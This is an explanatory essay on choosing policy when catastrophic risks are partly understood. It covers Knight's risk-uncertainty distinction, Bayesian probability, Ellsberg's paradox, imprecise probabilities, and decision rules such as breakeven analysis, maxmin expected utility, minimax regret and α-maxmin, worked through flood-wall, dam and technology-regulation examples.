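# Choosing Policy When a Catastrophic Risk Is Only Partly Understood

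## What does it mean for a risk to be partly known and partly deeply uncertain?

A catastrophic risk is a possible harm on a very large scale, such as a severe pandemic, extreme warming or a failure of advanced artificial intelligence. Policymakers usually know something about such risks, and often a good deal, but their knowledge has gaps. They may understand how the harm would come about but have no idea how likely it is. They may also have decades of records on smaller versions of an event but none on a catastrophic one. Economists, philosophers and operations researchers (who apply mathematics to planning) have long studied how to make decisions in this position.

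Climate policy shows why calling a whole risk "known" or "unknown" can discard most of the information available about it. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) describes a study from 2000 in which Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, subsidies for energy-efficient technology, and a combination of the two. They had a single figure for the carbon dioxide in the air before industrialisation, about 280 parts per million. They had only a range, from 0 to 0.1, for the elasticity of economic growth with respect to the cost of energy, which measures how strongly growth responds when energy becomes more expensive. They did not settle on a probability that climate change would do heavy damage, and instead worked out which policy performed best under each probability that someone might assign to it.

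### Known probabilities and expected utility

Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, drew the classic distinction between measurable and unmeasurable uncertainty. Knight, an American economist, wanted to explain where business profit comes from. He argued that it must come from bearing unmeasurable uncertainty, because a firm can insure against a measurable chance of loss or plan around it. He called only the measurable kind "risk". In ordinary speech a risk is any possible harm, so "known probabilities" is a clearer name for his category.

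His test is whether a case belongs to a group of similar cases whose spread of outcomes we know, either by calculation, as with dice, or from records, as with house fires. An insurer cannot tell which houses will burn this year but can be fairly sure roughly how many will. A nearly unique situation belongs to no such group.

Two of Knight's qualifications matter for catastrophes. First, a one-off event can still have a known probability if someone can work out what would happen in a hundred hypothetical trials. Second, people can usually count on gains in one venture to offset losses in another, but not when a single decision puts their whole fortune or life at stake. A known chance of catastrophe is therefore harder to accept than an equal known chance of a house fire.

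With known probabilities there is a standard way to choose. Expected utility is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, and the rule is to take the option with the highest sum. Suppose a town can build a flood wall for $3 million. Over the life of the wall there is a 5 percent chance of a flood that would do $100 million of damage, and the wall would stop it completely. Let each dollar lost count equally. Without the wall the expected loss is 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 0 = $5 million. With the wall the town loses $3 million for certain, so it should build. If the chance of a flood were 2 percent, the expected loss without the wall would be only $2 million, and the town should save its money. (A town that the flood would ruin may count the last million lost as worse than the first. That changes the values that go into the sum, and leaves the method as it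 was.)

### Deep uncertainty and ignorance

The whole calculation depends on the 5 percent. In *The General Theory of Employment*, Keynes (1937) thought that people often have no such probability to use. He did not consider roulette uncertain in his sense, and he considered life expectancy only slightly uncertain and the weather moderately so. But for the prospect of a European war, the price of copper twenty years ahead, and the obsolescence of a new invention, he saw no scientific basis for any calculable probability: "We simply do not know." He could name the war and could have said roughly what it would involve, but he could not say how probable it was.

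Keynes observed that people who have to act without knowing the probabilities behave as if they had calculated them, and he listed three habits that let them do so. They assume that the future will resemble the present more than past experience warrants, they treat current prices and opinion as a correct summary of future prospects, and they copy everybody else. He thought all three habits had a weak basis and expected people to abandon them suddenly.

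Operations researchers have since named this condition deep uncertainty and defined it more fully. *Deep uncertainty*, an encyclopedia entry by Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel (2013), uses a 2003 definition, under which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the right model of how a system works, the probabilities of its key quantities, or how to value the outcomes. People may therefore doubt what their actions would lead to, as well as how likely each outcome is. The Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water supplier in Southern California, faced disagreement about probabilities with a 25-year supply plan that it completed in 2005. Its managers, constituents and elected officials did not all agree on how likely the effects of climate change were. Any one of them could have calculated expected utility from a personal estimate, but the agency had no agreed estimate to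 use.

Better data may settle a dispute over rainfall, but it can't settle a disagreement about values, such as how much a life in 2100 should count against a life now. Andreoletti, Chiffi and Taebi (2022), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on "severe uncertainty", extend the idea to cases where the ethical questions are unclear or where nobody is sure which theory of rational choice is correct. Under that definition, nearly every political decision qualifies. The term is more useful if it covers only doubt about probabilities and about the model that links actions to outcomes.

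A probability can be impossible to estimate for several reasons. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, mentions events that are new or will never repeat, systems whose parts interact in unforeseeable ways, and outcomes that depend on too many factors, most of them hard to identify beforehand. Catastrophes often fit all of these descriptions. Some economists argue that every choice reveals a probability, so no one ever truly lacks one.

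Ignorance goes a step further, because some of the possible outcomes are missing from the list. Knight allowed for it when he mentioned occurrences so revolutionary and unexpected that failing to foresee them could hardly be called an error of judgment. Walker and colleagues treat recognised ignorance as the deepest level of deep uncertainty. Ignorance deserves a separate word because people cannot look for a way to prevent a harm they cannot name, so they have to prepare in some other way.

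Walker and colleagues give the financial crisis as an example. Trouble in American mortgages in 2007 led to a credit crunch, then to bank failures, and then to a deep global recession in 2009. Most people did not expect this chain of events, though Walker and colleagues concede that some had forecast the mortgage crisis. So whether an outcome is on the list of known possibilities depends on who made the list, and an official who consults too few people may wrongly conclude that nobody has foreseen it.

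The phrase "unknown unknowns", which Donald Rumsfeld made famous in 2002 as US defence secretary, blurs the distinction between deep uncertainty and ignorance. Andreoletti and colleagues apply the phrase to Keynes's examples, but one of them, a European war, was widely recognised as a possibility in 1937.

### A matter of degree

Luce and Raiffa's influential 1957 textbook sorted decisions into three kinds: the outcome is certain, its probability is known, or its probability is completely unknown or even meaningless. Most real cases fall between the last two. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a further category for cases where the evidence supports imprecise probabilities but not precise ones. Sunstein uses the term "bounded uncertainty" for a version of this in which people know that the probability lies within some range but know nothing about where in that range it lies.

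The width of the range determines where a risk falls on the scale. In Sunstein's example, people effectively know the probability of disaster if it lies between 1.99 and 2 percent, but they know almost nothing about it if it lies between 1 and 99 percent. A range for a probability differs from a range for a quantity, such as the 0 to 0.1 in the climate study, which limited the possible values but left open how likely each one was.

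Walker and colleagues divide the range between complete certainty and total ignorance into five levels. At one level, planners cannot put numbers on the possible futures but can still rank them by likelihood. For example, air travel forecasters may draw up three scenarios for three rates of economic growth and judge one more likely than another. They can use that ranking even though they have neither a probability nor a range.

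How precisely people need to know a probability depends on the decision they face. The flood wall is worth building whenever the chance of a flood is above 3 percent, since 3 percent of $100 million is the price of the wall. This is the breakeven probability, at which the two options are equally good. Suppose hydrologists can say only that the chance lies between 4 and 99 percent. That range is nearly useless as a forecast, but the town can still decide, because the wall is worth building at every probability in it. Suppose instead that they put the chance between 2.9 and 3.1 percent. They now know the probability almost exactly, but the town can no longer tell from the calculation whether to build. The choice matters little in this case, because the wrong one would cost the town at most $100,000 in expectation.

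A risk can also move along the scale in either direction. Sunstein notes that as people learn more, ignorance may turn into uncertainty about named outcomes, and then into known probabilities. But Walker and colleagues point out that research on a complicated process sometimes uncovers doubts that nobody had recognised, leaving people less certain than before.

### What people can know separately

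So far the scale has mostly concerned probability, which is only one feature of a risk. Mogensen and Thorstad report a scheme that classifies uncertainty by its location in a model, which may be the choice of what to include, the equations, the fixed parameters, or the input data. The degree of uncertainty can differ between these parts, so an analyst may be confident of the inputs and parameters but unsure of the equations that connect them.

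The same independence holds for the features that matter to policy: the causal mechanism, the list of outcomes, their size, their probability, their timing, and how well countermeasures work. Seismologists understand how strain builds up along a fault until the rock gives way, but they cannot predict the year. Actuaries used records of deaths to build usable life expectancy tables long before doctors could explain most of those deaths. Sailors learned that citrus fruit reliably prevents scurvy well before anyone had heard of vitamin C. We may be almost certain that something better will replace Keynes's new invention but have no idea when.

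Sometimes the poorly understood part of a risk is how governments will respond to it. A 2007 analysis of the US government's guarantee for terrorism insurance treated 17 assumptions as deeply uncertain. Some concerned the type of attack. Others concerned what the federal government would do afterwards, including whether a future Congress would compensate uninsured property owners, which better intelligence about terrorists would not have revealed.

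Overlooking this independence leads to two mistakes. Someone who understands the mechanism well may feel equally sure about the size or timing of the harm, without any further evidence. Or they may dismiss a harm because nobody can put a probability on it, even when the mechanism is clear and the damage would be enormous.

### Four patterns of partial knowledge

Many combinations are possible. Four of them come up often in debates about catastrophic risk.

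| Pattern | Example | What people know | What they lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes known, probabilities not | The prospect of a European war, seen from 1937 | What could happen, and roughly how bad it would be | Any well-founded number for its likelihood |
| Probability known within a range | A regulator who can place the chance of a catastrophic pandemic above 2 and below 30 percent | The limits | Where between the limits the truth lies |
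| Ordinary outcomes measured, extremes not | A river with a century of flood records, and a dam that only a far larger flood would break | How often the usual floods come | How often the flood that breaks the dam would come |
| A list of known possibilities plus an unlisted remainder | Mortgage lending before 2007, for a lender whose list stopped at defaults and falling house prices | The harms on the list | The chain from defaults to a global recession |

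One risk may fit several rows at once, as in the climate study. Telling the rows apart matters because different kinds of reasoning are possible in each.

People who know the possible outcomes but not their probabilities cannot do the flood-wall calculation, but they can compare the outcomes directly. If one option does better than another whatever happens, they can choose it without knowing the probabilities. Sunstein gives the example of a regulation that costs $100 million and brings benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion, which is worth having because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. In most choices, though, each option is better in some futures and worse in others. People can then still ask how much worse the worst outcome is than the alternatives, and what they would give up to avoid it. To answer, they need at least a rough idea of how large the differences between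 outcomes are, because a ranking from best to worst doesn't provide enough information.

With a range, people can calculate expected utility at both ends. In a simple case like the town's, the expected loss rises in a straight line with the probability of the flood, so an option that is better at both ends is also better everywhere between them. If a different option is better at each end, the town at least knows the probability at which the better option changes, and can ask whether further study is likely to move the whole range above or below it.

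Where people have measured only the ordinary outcomes, the calculation is reliable for those outcomes but may leave out most of the expected loss. Suppose ordinary floods cost a valley an average of $2 million a year, and a dam failure would cost $10 billion. If the dam has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing each year, it adds $100,000 to the expected annual loss, a small share of the total. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, it adds $10 million, five times the loss from ordinary floods. A century without a failure does little to show which chance is correct, because the probability of such a century is about 99.9 percent at the lower chance and about 90 percent at the higher one.

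None of these methods covers harms that nobody has listed. An analyst can set aside some probability for "something else", and decision theorists have formal ways to do so, but this does not tell anyone which defence to build. For these harms, planners can only prepare in ways that do not depend on knowing what the harm will be. Walker and colleagues describe policies for resilience, under which planners accept that a shock will hurt at first and concentrate on quick recovery, and adaptive policies, which planners revise as conditions change. Money in reserve, unlike a flood wall, is useful after a bank failure as well as a flood.

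## Why not simply put a probability on the unknown part?

A Bayesian would tell the town with the flood wall to make its best guess at the chance of a flood and then choose by expected utility as usual. On the Bayesian view, a probability measures how strongly someone believes something, so anyone with a belief about floods, wars or new technologies has a probability to work with, however thin the evidence. This view has dominated economics since the 1950s, and the case for it is better than it may sound.

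### Reading probabilities from choices

In 1926 the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey worked out how to measure a belief by what a person will do because of it. *The Next Swan*, an essay on his philosophy, retells his example of a traveller at a crossroads who is unsure of the way. The distance the traveller will go to check shows how confident he is. Bets can put a number on that confidence. Ramsey tied a probability of 1/3 to the kind of belief that would lead to a bet at 2 to 1, since a person who stakes $1 to win $2 breaks even by winning one time in three.

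The method works for Keynes's European war as well as for a die, and the person answering needs no statistics on wars. An interviewer offers her a choice between $100 if war breaks out within ten years and $100 if she draws a red ball from an urn of 100 balls. If she takes the war bet when the urn holds 10 red balls and the urn bet when it holds 30, her probability of war is between 10 and 30 percent. The interviewer can narrow that range by changing the number of red balls.

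The American statistician Leonard Savage worked out the conditions a person's choices must meet for this measurement to succeed. She must be able to rank any two options, and her rankings must not run in a circle. She must never choose an option that does worse than another in some cases and better in none. The event she would rather bet on must not depend on the size of the prize. Under Savage's most important condition, the sure-thing principle, she must ignore any case in which the two options she is comparing give the same result. If two sea wall designs perform identically in westerly storms, for example, her preference between them should depend only on how they perform in easterly storms. That preference should stay the same if both designs become better or worse by the same amount in westerly storms.

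Savage proved that if someone's choices meet these conditions and a few technical ones, exactly one set of probabilities fits them, and the person chooses as if maximising expected utility with those probabilities. He offered the conditions as rules people would want to follow on reflection. In *Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, Savage (1972) still called personal probability the best key yet known to any application of probability.

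Ramsey also argued that such numbers should follow the rules of probability. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if there is a war, another pays $1 if there is no war, and someone will buy or sell either for 60 cents. A bookmaker sells her both for $1.20. Exactly one ticket will pay, so she loses 20 cents whatever happens. If her price for each were 40 cents, the bookmaker would buy both from her for 80 cents and collect $1. She avoids a sure loss only if her two prices add up to $1. Similar packages of bets guarantee a loss for anyone whose prices break the other rules of probability. Philosophers call such a package a Dutch book.

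The sure-loss argument assumes, though, that she has one price at which she will both buy and sell a ticket. Suppose instead that she will buy the war ticket only at 20 cents or less and sell it only at 60 cents or more, with matching limits of 40 and 80 cents for the no-war ticket. She then pays at most 60 cents for the pair and never sells it for less than $1.40, so the bookmaker cannot guarantee her a loss. The argument shows that someone with a single price for every bet should make those prices obey the rules of probability, but not that she must have single prices. Savage needs his conditions to rule out someone who prices bets as she does.

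Milton Friedman, who had worked with Savage on the theory of choice, rejected Knight's distinction between measurable and unmeasurable uncertainty. *Radical Uncertainty*, from the European money and finance forum SUERF, quotes him as writing, "We may treat people as if they assigned numerical probabilities to every conceivable event."

Putting a probability on the unknown part of a risk lets an official combine it with the known part in a single estimate. This method always gives an answer and always takes in new evidence, but the answer can depend almost entirely on the probability she starts with. Suppose the dam's failure would cost $10 billion, and its annual chance of failing is either 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 1,000. If she thinks the two equally likely, the average chance is about 1 in 2,000 and the expected loss is roughly $5 million a year. If the dam then stands for a century, updating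 on that evidence lowers her estimate only slightly, to $4.8 million. Had she started with odds of nine to one on the lower figure, her first estimate would have been about $1.1 million.

### Ellsberg's urn

Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, looked for choices in which sensible people would break Savage's conditions and keep breaking them after thinking it over. His best-known example involves partial knowledge. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an undisclosed proportion. Someone will draw one ball at random, and a person has to choose first between bets I and II, then between bets III and IV.

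| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 | exactly 1/3 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 | 0 to 2/3 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 | 1/3 to 1 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 | exactly 2/3 |

The most common answer was to prefer I to II and IV to III. Either preference alone fits some set of probabilities, but no set fits both. To see why, let *r*, *b* and *y* be the person's probabilities for red, black and yellow, which add up to 1. Let *U* be the utility of $100 and *u* the utility of $0, with *U* greater than *u*.

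1. The expected utility of bet I is *rU* + (1 − *r*)*u*, and that of bet II is *bU* + (1 − *b*)*u*.
2. The first minus the second is (*r* − *b*)(*U* − *u*). Preferring I to II means that this is positive, so *r* > *b*.
3. The expected utility of bet III is (*r* + *y*)*U* + *bu*, and that of bet IV is (*b* + *y*)*U* + *ru*.
4. Bet IV minus bet III is (*b* − *r*)(*U* − *u*). Preferring IV to III means that this is positive, so *b* > *r*.
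5. Red would have to be more likely than black, and black more likely than red.

Mistaken beliefs about the urn can't explain the pattern, because the derivation never uses the fact that a third of the balls are red. Suspicion of the experimenter doesn't explain it either, since someone who suspects that there are hardly any black balls should choose I and then III. An ordinary dislike of gambling can't explain it, because the conclusion holds for any utilities that rank $100 above nothing.

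The pattern violates the sure-thing principle. Both bets in each pair pay the same on yellow, nothing in the first pair and $100 in the second. If that shared payoff is irrelevant to the choice, anyone who prefers I to II should also prefer III to IV.

### A mistake, or a response to thin evidence?

If the pattern were a mistake, people would presumably drop it once somebody pointed out the contradiction. Some do, and a few never show it. The economists Paul Samuelson and Gerard Debreu followed the axioms, or said they would. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa broke them by instinct, felt guilty and went back to his analysis. But the economist Jacob Marschak broke them cheerfully, and Savage, when Ellsberg last tested him, broke his own principle and wanted to stand by his choices.

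These were informal questions to an unusual group of people, so they are poor evidence of how common or strong the pattern is. Later laboratory experiments found it repeatedly, but it was not strong in all of them. Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve, in *How Much Ambiguity Aversion*, used an urn with ten red balls and twenty black or white ones, and looked for the point at which people were indifferent between bets with known and unknown probabilities. In their results, ambiguity aversion, the preference for known probabilities over unknown ones when other things are equal, was only a secondary phenomenon. For policy, it matters whether there is a good reason for this preference, and its popularity would be little evidence of that.

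Ellsberg thought there was. In both pairs, people usually choose the bet with a known chance of winning. He argued that besides the prizes and the likelihoods, people consider how much information they have about the likelihoods, how reliable it is, and whether the sources agree. Savage had already admitted in his book that we feel surer of some probabilities than others, and complained that neither his theory nor any other he knew could make the difference precise.

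Ellsberg imagined a defender of the axioms who objects that a best estimate already gives the bad possibilities their proper weight, so worrying about them further counts them twice. The chooser replies that she would bet pennies on her best estimate, but when the stakes are high she also wants to know how badly she might do if the estimate is poor. She therefore prefers options whose expected value changes little across the estimates she considers reasonable. This seems a fair reply when the stakes are catastrophic and the estimate is weak, but her preference can mean accepting slightly worse odds. In a version with two urns, many of Ellsberg's subjects still preferred the urn with known contents when it held 49 winning balls and 51 losing ones.

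Raiffa's objection is harder to answer. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin before the draw to decide which bet she takes. Plan A gives her bet I on heads and bet IV on tails, while plan B gives her bet II on heads and bet III on tails. If she has the usual preferences, she prefers plan A's bet whichever way the coin lands, so she should prefer plan A. But whichever ball is drawn, each plan gives her exactly an even chance of $100, so she would be preferring one of two identical gambles.

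Ellsberg replied, with some justification, that the coin changes the choice, because it turns two bets with unknown odds into a plan with known odds. Someone who dislikes unknown odds can consistently be indifferent between the plans and still prefer bet I to bet II when those are her only options. The objection is still relevant to policy. A person who holds bets II and III on the same draw gets exactly $100 whatever the colour, although each bet alone has unknown odds. A government that judges every project separately may therefore pay to avoid uncertainties that would have cancelled out across its projects. The risk of a catastrophe usually can't be offset this way, because few projects bring gains when civilisation collapses.

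Ellsberg also saw that this kind of caution tends to protect the status quo. People think, sometimes wrongly, that they know the odds of what they already do, while the uncertainty about an innovation is obvious. A hospital might keep a drug that harms 1 patient in 100 and refuse a new one that harms between 1 in 90 and 1 in 10,000, although the new drug is better over nearly the whole range. Ambiguity aversion can be reasonable and still lead to a bad choice if people give it too much weight.

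### A set of probabilities in place of one

When the evidence doesn't justify a single probability, an analyst can write down every probability that the evidence allows. An imprecise probability is a set of probability functions, each of which assigns a number to every outcome and obeys the usual rules. For Ellsberg's urn, the set contains every function that gives red 1/3, black λ, and yellow 2/3 − λ, where λ is between 0 and 2/3. A Bayesian who gives each colour 1/3 would use the same function for an urn known to contain 30 balls of each colour. An analyst using imprecise probabilities would represent the two urns differently, because the set for the second urn would contain only that function.

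It also preserves what people know about combinations. Every function in the set gives black or yellow a combined chance of exactly 2/3, although neither colour has a known chance by itself. An analyst who recorded only two separate ranges, 0 to 2/3 for black and 0 to 2/3 for yellow, would lose that fact.

Other formal methods give up the ordinary rules of probability. Andreoletti and colleagues list several, including the economist George Shackle's theory, which replaces probability with potential surprise. Degrees of surprise need not add up to a fixed total, so someone can find both war and peace completely unsurprising.

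One drawback of imprecise probabilities is that they may leave options unranked, so a minister who asks which option is better may get no answer. Bet II is better than bet I if λ is above 1/3 and worse if it is below, and the set includes values on both sides. This is different from being indifferent between the bets. If the person were indifferent, raising the prize on bet II to $101 would make it the better choice, but the improved bet is still worse for most values of λ below 1/3.

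A further rule can force a ranking, for instance by judging each option by its lowest expected payoff over the set. But a person who follows that rule can become inconsistent over time. Suppose she holds bet III. The lowest expected payoff is $33.33 for bet III and $66.67 for bet IV, so she pays $1 to swap. The experimenter then draws a ball and truthfully announces whether it is yellow. If it is, both bets pay $100 and the swap gained her nothing. If it is not, bet III now pays only on red and bet IV only on black. She updates every function in her set, which makes the chance of red (1/3) ÷ (1/3 + λ). This lies between 1/3 and 1, while the chance of black lies between 0 and 2/3. Bet III now has the higher lowest expected payoff, so she pays another dollar to swap back. Whatever the colour of the ball, she ends up one or two dollars worse off than if she had never traded.

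She may also refuse information. If she expects to switch back on hearing that the ball is not yellow, she knows the announcement will leave her with the payoffs of bet III instead of bet IV. This would reduce her lowest expected payoff by about $33, so she would pay not to hear the announcement. A Bayesian with a single probability function never expects to lose by hearing free information in a problem like this, because she can always ignore it. The equivalent for a regulator would be paying to stop a sound safety study.

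Defenders of imprecise probabilities reply that she could look ahead and decline the first swap, or make a plan and keep to it. Keeping to a plan is harder for a government than for one person, because a government cannot easily bind its successors. These problems are worst when there is the least evidence, which is also when a single probability is hardest to defend. They shrink as the set of probabilities narrows. If λ were known to lie between 0.30 and 0.36, for example, the lowest expected payoffs of bets III and IV would differ by less than $3.

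### Equal chances of what?

A Bayesian with no evidence about black and yellow must still assign them probabilities. The traditional method is the principle of insufficient reason, which treats possibilities as equally likely when there is no reason to think one likelier than another. For Ellsberg's urn, it gives black and yellow a probability of 1/3 each. Even Knight thought that a man who knew only that an urn held red and black balls would have to bet as if the chances were equal. Ellsberg pointed out that, if Knight was right, Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty would make little difference to how people act.

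The recipe's result depends on how someone divides up the possibilities, even when the urn stays the same. If the yellow balls might be lemon or gold, there are three possibilities for the 60 unknown balls, and each gets a third of 2/3. Black drops from 1/3 to 2/9, and bet I becomes better than bet II. If black is divided into two shades instead, it rises to 4/9, and bet II becomes the better one. A town councillor who dislikes the flood wall could use the same trick. He could list 33 kinds of harmless outcome beside the single flood, which would put the flood's chance at 1 in 34, or 2.9 percent, just below the breakeven probability of 3 percent.

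Choosing sensible categories does not always solve the problem. Suppose engineers know only that the dam's annual chance of failure is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. If every probability in that range is equally likely, the average is about 1 in 2,000 and the expected loss is again about $5 million a year. Engineers also describe such events by their return period, the average number of years between them, which here is between 1,000 and 100,000 years. If every return period in that range is equally likely, the average annual chance is about 1 in 21,500 and the expected loss is about $465,000 a year. Both calculations use the same limits and no other information about the chance of failure, yet the first expected loss is nearly eleven times the second.

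Sunstein rejects the principle of insufficient reason as arbitrary, because lacking a reason to think some possibilities are likelier than others doesn't justify thinking they are equally likely. Many Bayesians would agree. Bruno de Finetti, who developed the subjective theory of probability around the same time as Ramsey, held that a probability is a person's actual belief and need not be the only justifiable one. This view avoids the problem, but in public policy it raises the question of whose belief should count.

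### A number worth acting on

The political theorist Jon Elster grants that a questioner can always get someone to name a probability. A political scientist could estimate how likely Norway is to be a democracy in the year 3000, but Elster doubts that anyone would think of acting on the estimate. Sunstein makes a similar point in reply to Friedman. An observer could calculate probabilities from the way Sunstein's dogs react to cars, strangers and odd noises, but nobody would conclude that the dogs never face uncertainty. Sunstein also asks on what basis a Bayesian could choose between a 10 percent and a 60 percent probability of horrific harm from artificial intelligence within fifty years.

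Friedman and Sunstein are partly addressing different questions. Friedman's claim is about how an economist may describe behaviour, while Sunstein asks whether the probabilities are well founded enough to guide a regulator. An economist could predict someone's bets perfectly from that person's beliefs even if the beliefs were groundless. But Sunstein concedes too much when he agrees that people's choices suggest probabilities. No probabilities fit the choices of someone who picks bets I and IV, so for such people Friedman's claim fails even as a description.

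The Bayesian's best answer is that the town has to choose anyway, because not building the wall is also a choice. On the simple dollar calculation, a council that votes against the wall but names no probability acts as if the chance were below 3 percent, without having to defend that view. Stated probabilities are easier to criticize and compare. If one ministry spends as if a pandemic had a 10 percent chance and another as if it had a 0.1 percent chance, moving money between them could save more lives, but nobody may notice unless the numbers are stated.

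This is a good argument for making and publishing estimates, but a weaker one for relying on a single estimate. The town can decide without agreeing on a figure, since people whose estimates are all above 3 percent can vote for the wall even if those estimates differ. The decision about the dam does depend on the figure. If reinforcing it for $1 million a year would remove the danger, that is worth doing when the expected loss is $5 million but not when it is $465,000. An official who reports only one of those figures has in effect made the decision by choosing between probabilities and return periods, and the people downstream may never learn that there was a choice.

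## Which decision rules combine known and unknown parts?

Officials must decide on a policy even when they will not commit to one probability. Economists have proposed several rules for choosing a policy based on a range of probabilities or an estimate nobody fully trusts. The rules sometimes lead to opposite choices in the same case, so the easiest way to compare them is to apply each one to a single example.

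Suppose a regulator must either let a new technology proceed or restrict it. Proceeding is worth 100 if no catastrophe follows and −1,000 if one does. Restricting is worth 60 without a catastrophe, because the public loses some of the benefits, and −200 with one, because the restrictions limit the damage. These values are utilities, so the regulator can average them. The probability of a catastrophe, *p*, is the same under both policies, and she knows only a range for *p*.

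The expected utility of proceeding is 100(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p*, which simplifies to 100 − 1,100*p*. For restricting it is 60 − 260*p*.

| Probability of catastrophe | Proceeding | Restricting | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 98.9 | 59.7 | Proceeding, by 39.2 |
| 1 percent | 89 | 57.4 | Proceeding, by 31.6 |
| 5 percent | 45 | 47 | Restricting, by 2 |
| 20 percent | −120 | 8 | Restricting, by 128 |

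### Finding the breakeven probability

Proceeding is better by 40 if there is no catastrophe, and restricting is better by 800 if there is one. If *p* is the probability of a catastrophe, the policies are equally good when 40(1 − *p*) = 800*p*, so the breakeven probability is 40/840, or about 4.8 percent. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (Dominitz and Manski, 2026) gives the same formula for a doctor who must choose between observing a patient and treating her aggressively, for instance by removing a tumour that may be harmless. Medical researchers were already studying that choice in the 1970s.

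As with the flood wall, the regulator needs to know only whether the probability is above or below the breakeven. Breakeven analysis also works when severity is unknown. Suppose she is confident that *p* is 1 percent but unsure how bad a catastrophe would be if the technology went ahead. With the other three values unchanged, restricting is better only if that outcome is worse than about −4,160, more than four times the −1,000 assumed above. She can then ask scientists whether harm on that scale is plausible.

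The breakeven probability depends on what the restrictions achieve. If they halved the probability of a catastrophe as well as limiting the damage, restricting would be the better policy if proceeding carried more than about a 4.1 percent chance of catastrophe.

Breakeven analysis does not settle the choice when the range includes values above and below the breakeven point. Two such ranges, 1 to 20 percent and 0.1 to 5 percent, show how the other rules differ.

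### Judging by the worst probability

Maxmin expected utility tells the regulator to score each policy by its lowest expected utility over the range and take the higher score:

score = minimum of EU(policy, *p*) over every admissible *p*

With a range of 1 to 20 percent, proceeding scores −120 and restricting scores 8, so she restricts. With a range of 0.1 to 5 percent, proceeding scores 45 and restricting scores 47, so she restricts again.

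Maxmin expected utility is less cautious than maximin, which compares only the worst outcomes. Maximin favours restricting even if the chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion, because −200 is better than −1,000. Under maxmin expected utility, the choice also depends on the range of *p*, so evidence that *p* could not exceed 4 percent would lead the regulator to proceed.

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave the rule its foundation in 1989. They relaxed Savage's conditions and added one about hedging, under which a person who finds two options equally good never thinks a mixture of them is worse. They proved that anyone whose choices meet these conditions acts as if she had a set of probabilities and judged each option by its lowest expected utility over the set. The rule accounts for the usual choices with Ellsberg's urn. But Gilboa and Schmeidler infer the set from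 a person's choices, so a regulator who takes her set from scientific evidence needs some other reason to judge each option only by its lowest expected utility.

With the range of 0.1 to 5 percent, that reason would have to be strong. If she restricts, she gives up 39.2 at the bottom of the range to gain 2 at the top. If her advisers lowered the upper limit from 5 to 4.7 percent, she would proceed. The decision can therefore depend on a difference of 0.3 percentage points at the end of the range where the evidence is likely to be thinnest. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (Cai, 2025), a review of models that combine climate science and economics, describes worst-case rules of this kind as often too conservative.

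### Judging by regret

Minimax regret also counts the benefits that a cautious regulator gives up. The regret of a policy at a given probability is the amount by which it falls short of the best policy for that probability:

regret(policy, *p*) = highest EU available at *p* − EU(policy, *p*)

She finds each policy's largest regret over the range and chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest. With a range of 1 to 20 percent, the largest regret is 128 for proceeding and 31.6 for restricting, so she restricts. With a range of 0.1 to 5 percent, it is 2 for proceeding and 39.2 for restricting, so she proceeds, whereas maxmin expected utility would have her restrict.

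A policymaker choosing between two options like these can minimise the largest regret by checking whether the midpoint of the range lies above the breakeven, as Dominitz and Manski show for their doctor. The midpoints here are 10.5 percent, well above the breakeven of 4.8 percent, and 2.55 percent, well below it.

The largest regret for each option is the same whether engineers describe the dam by annual probability or by return period. Leaving the dam alone costs between $100,000 and $10 million a year in expectation, and reinforcing it costs $1 million. The largest regret is therefore $9 million for leaving it alone and $900,000 for reinforcing it. Acting on the midpoint may look like assuming that every probability in the range is equally likely, but the result of that assumption did depend on which description the engineers used.

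Regret has a different weakness. The choice between two policies can depend on a third that nobody adopts. In the earlier example with a range of 1 to 20 percent, the regulator restricts. Someone then adds a third option, rushing ahead without safety checks, which is worth 210 if all goes well and −1,500 if it does not.

| Policy | Regret at 1 percent | Regret at 20 percent | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
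| Rushing ahead | 0 | 140 | 140 |
| Proceeding | 103.9 | 128 | 128 |
| Restricting | 135.5 | 0 | 135.5 |

With the reckless option included, proceeding has the smallest maximum regret, because the reckless option is so attractive at low probabilities of catastrophe that restricting looks like a large missed opportunity. A company that wanted permission to proceed could exploit this by proposing an even riskier plan, so anyone who uses the rule needs a defensible way to decide which options to compare.

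Researchers have used minimax regret in studies of climate and agriculture. Cai describes one study that applied it to climate policy when climate sensitivity and the harm from warming were both deeply uncertain. In another study, Cai and two colleagues used it to choose how much to invest in agricultural research without knowing how the world's population and economy would change. Minimax regret suits these problems because spending too much or too little has real drawbacks.

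### Giving the best case some weight

An α-maxmin rule scores each option by a weighted average of its lowest and highest expected utility over the range:

score = α × lowest EU + (1 − α) × highest EU

If α is 1, the rule is the same as maxmin expected utility, and a lower α makes the regulator more optimistic. The rule derives from a criterion that the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed in the early 1950s for weighing the best and worst outcomes. Farber (2012), in *Uncertainty*, built the "α-precautionary principle" on it. Farber, a professor of environmental law, wanted precaution to guard against losing large benefits as well as against disaster.

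Farber recommends taking a weighted average of the best and worst plausible cases, where α is the weight on the worst, partly because this rule requires so little. Officials decide which best and worst cases are plausible enough to consider and how optimistic to be in balancing them. If one model of a project predicts an expected harm of $1 billion and another predicts $10 billion, an α of 0.5 gives $5.5 billion, and an α of 0.8 gives $8.2 billion. In *Catastrophic uncertainty and regulatory impact analysis* (2022), Farber adds that legislators and journalists can check these judgements, whereas technical experts may hide them in a model.

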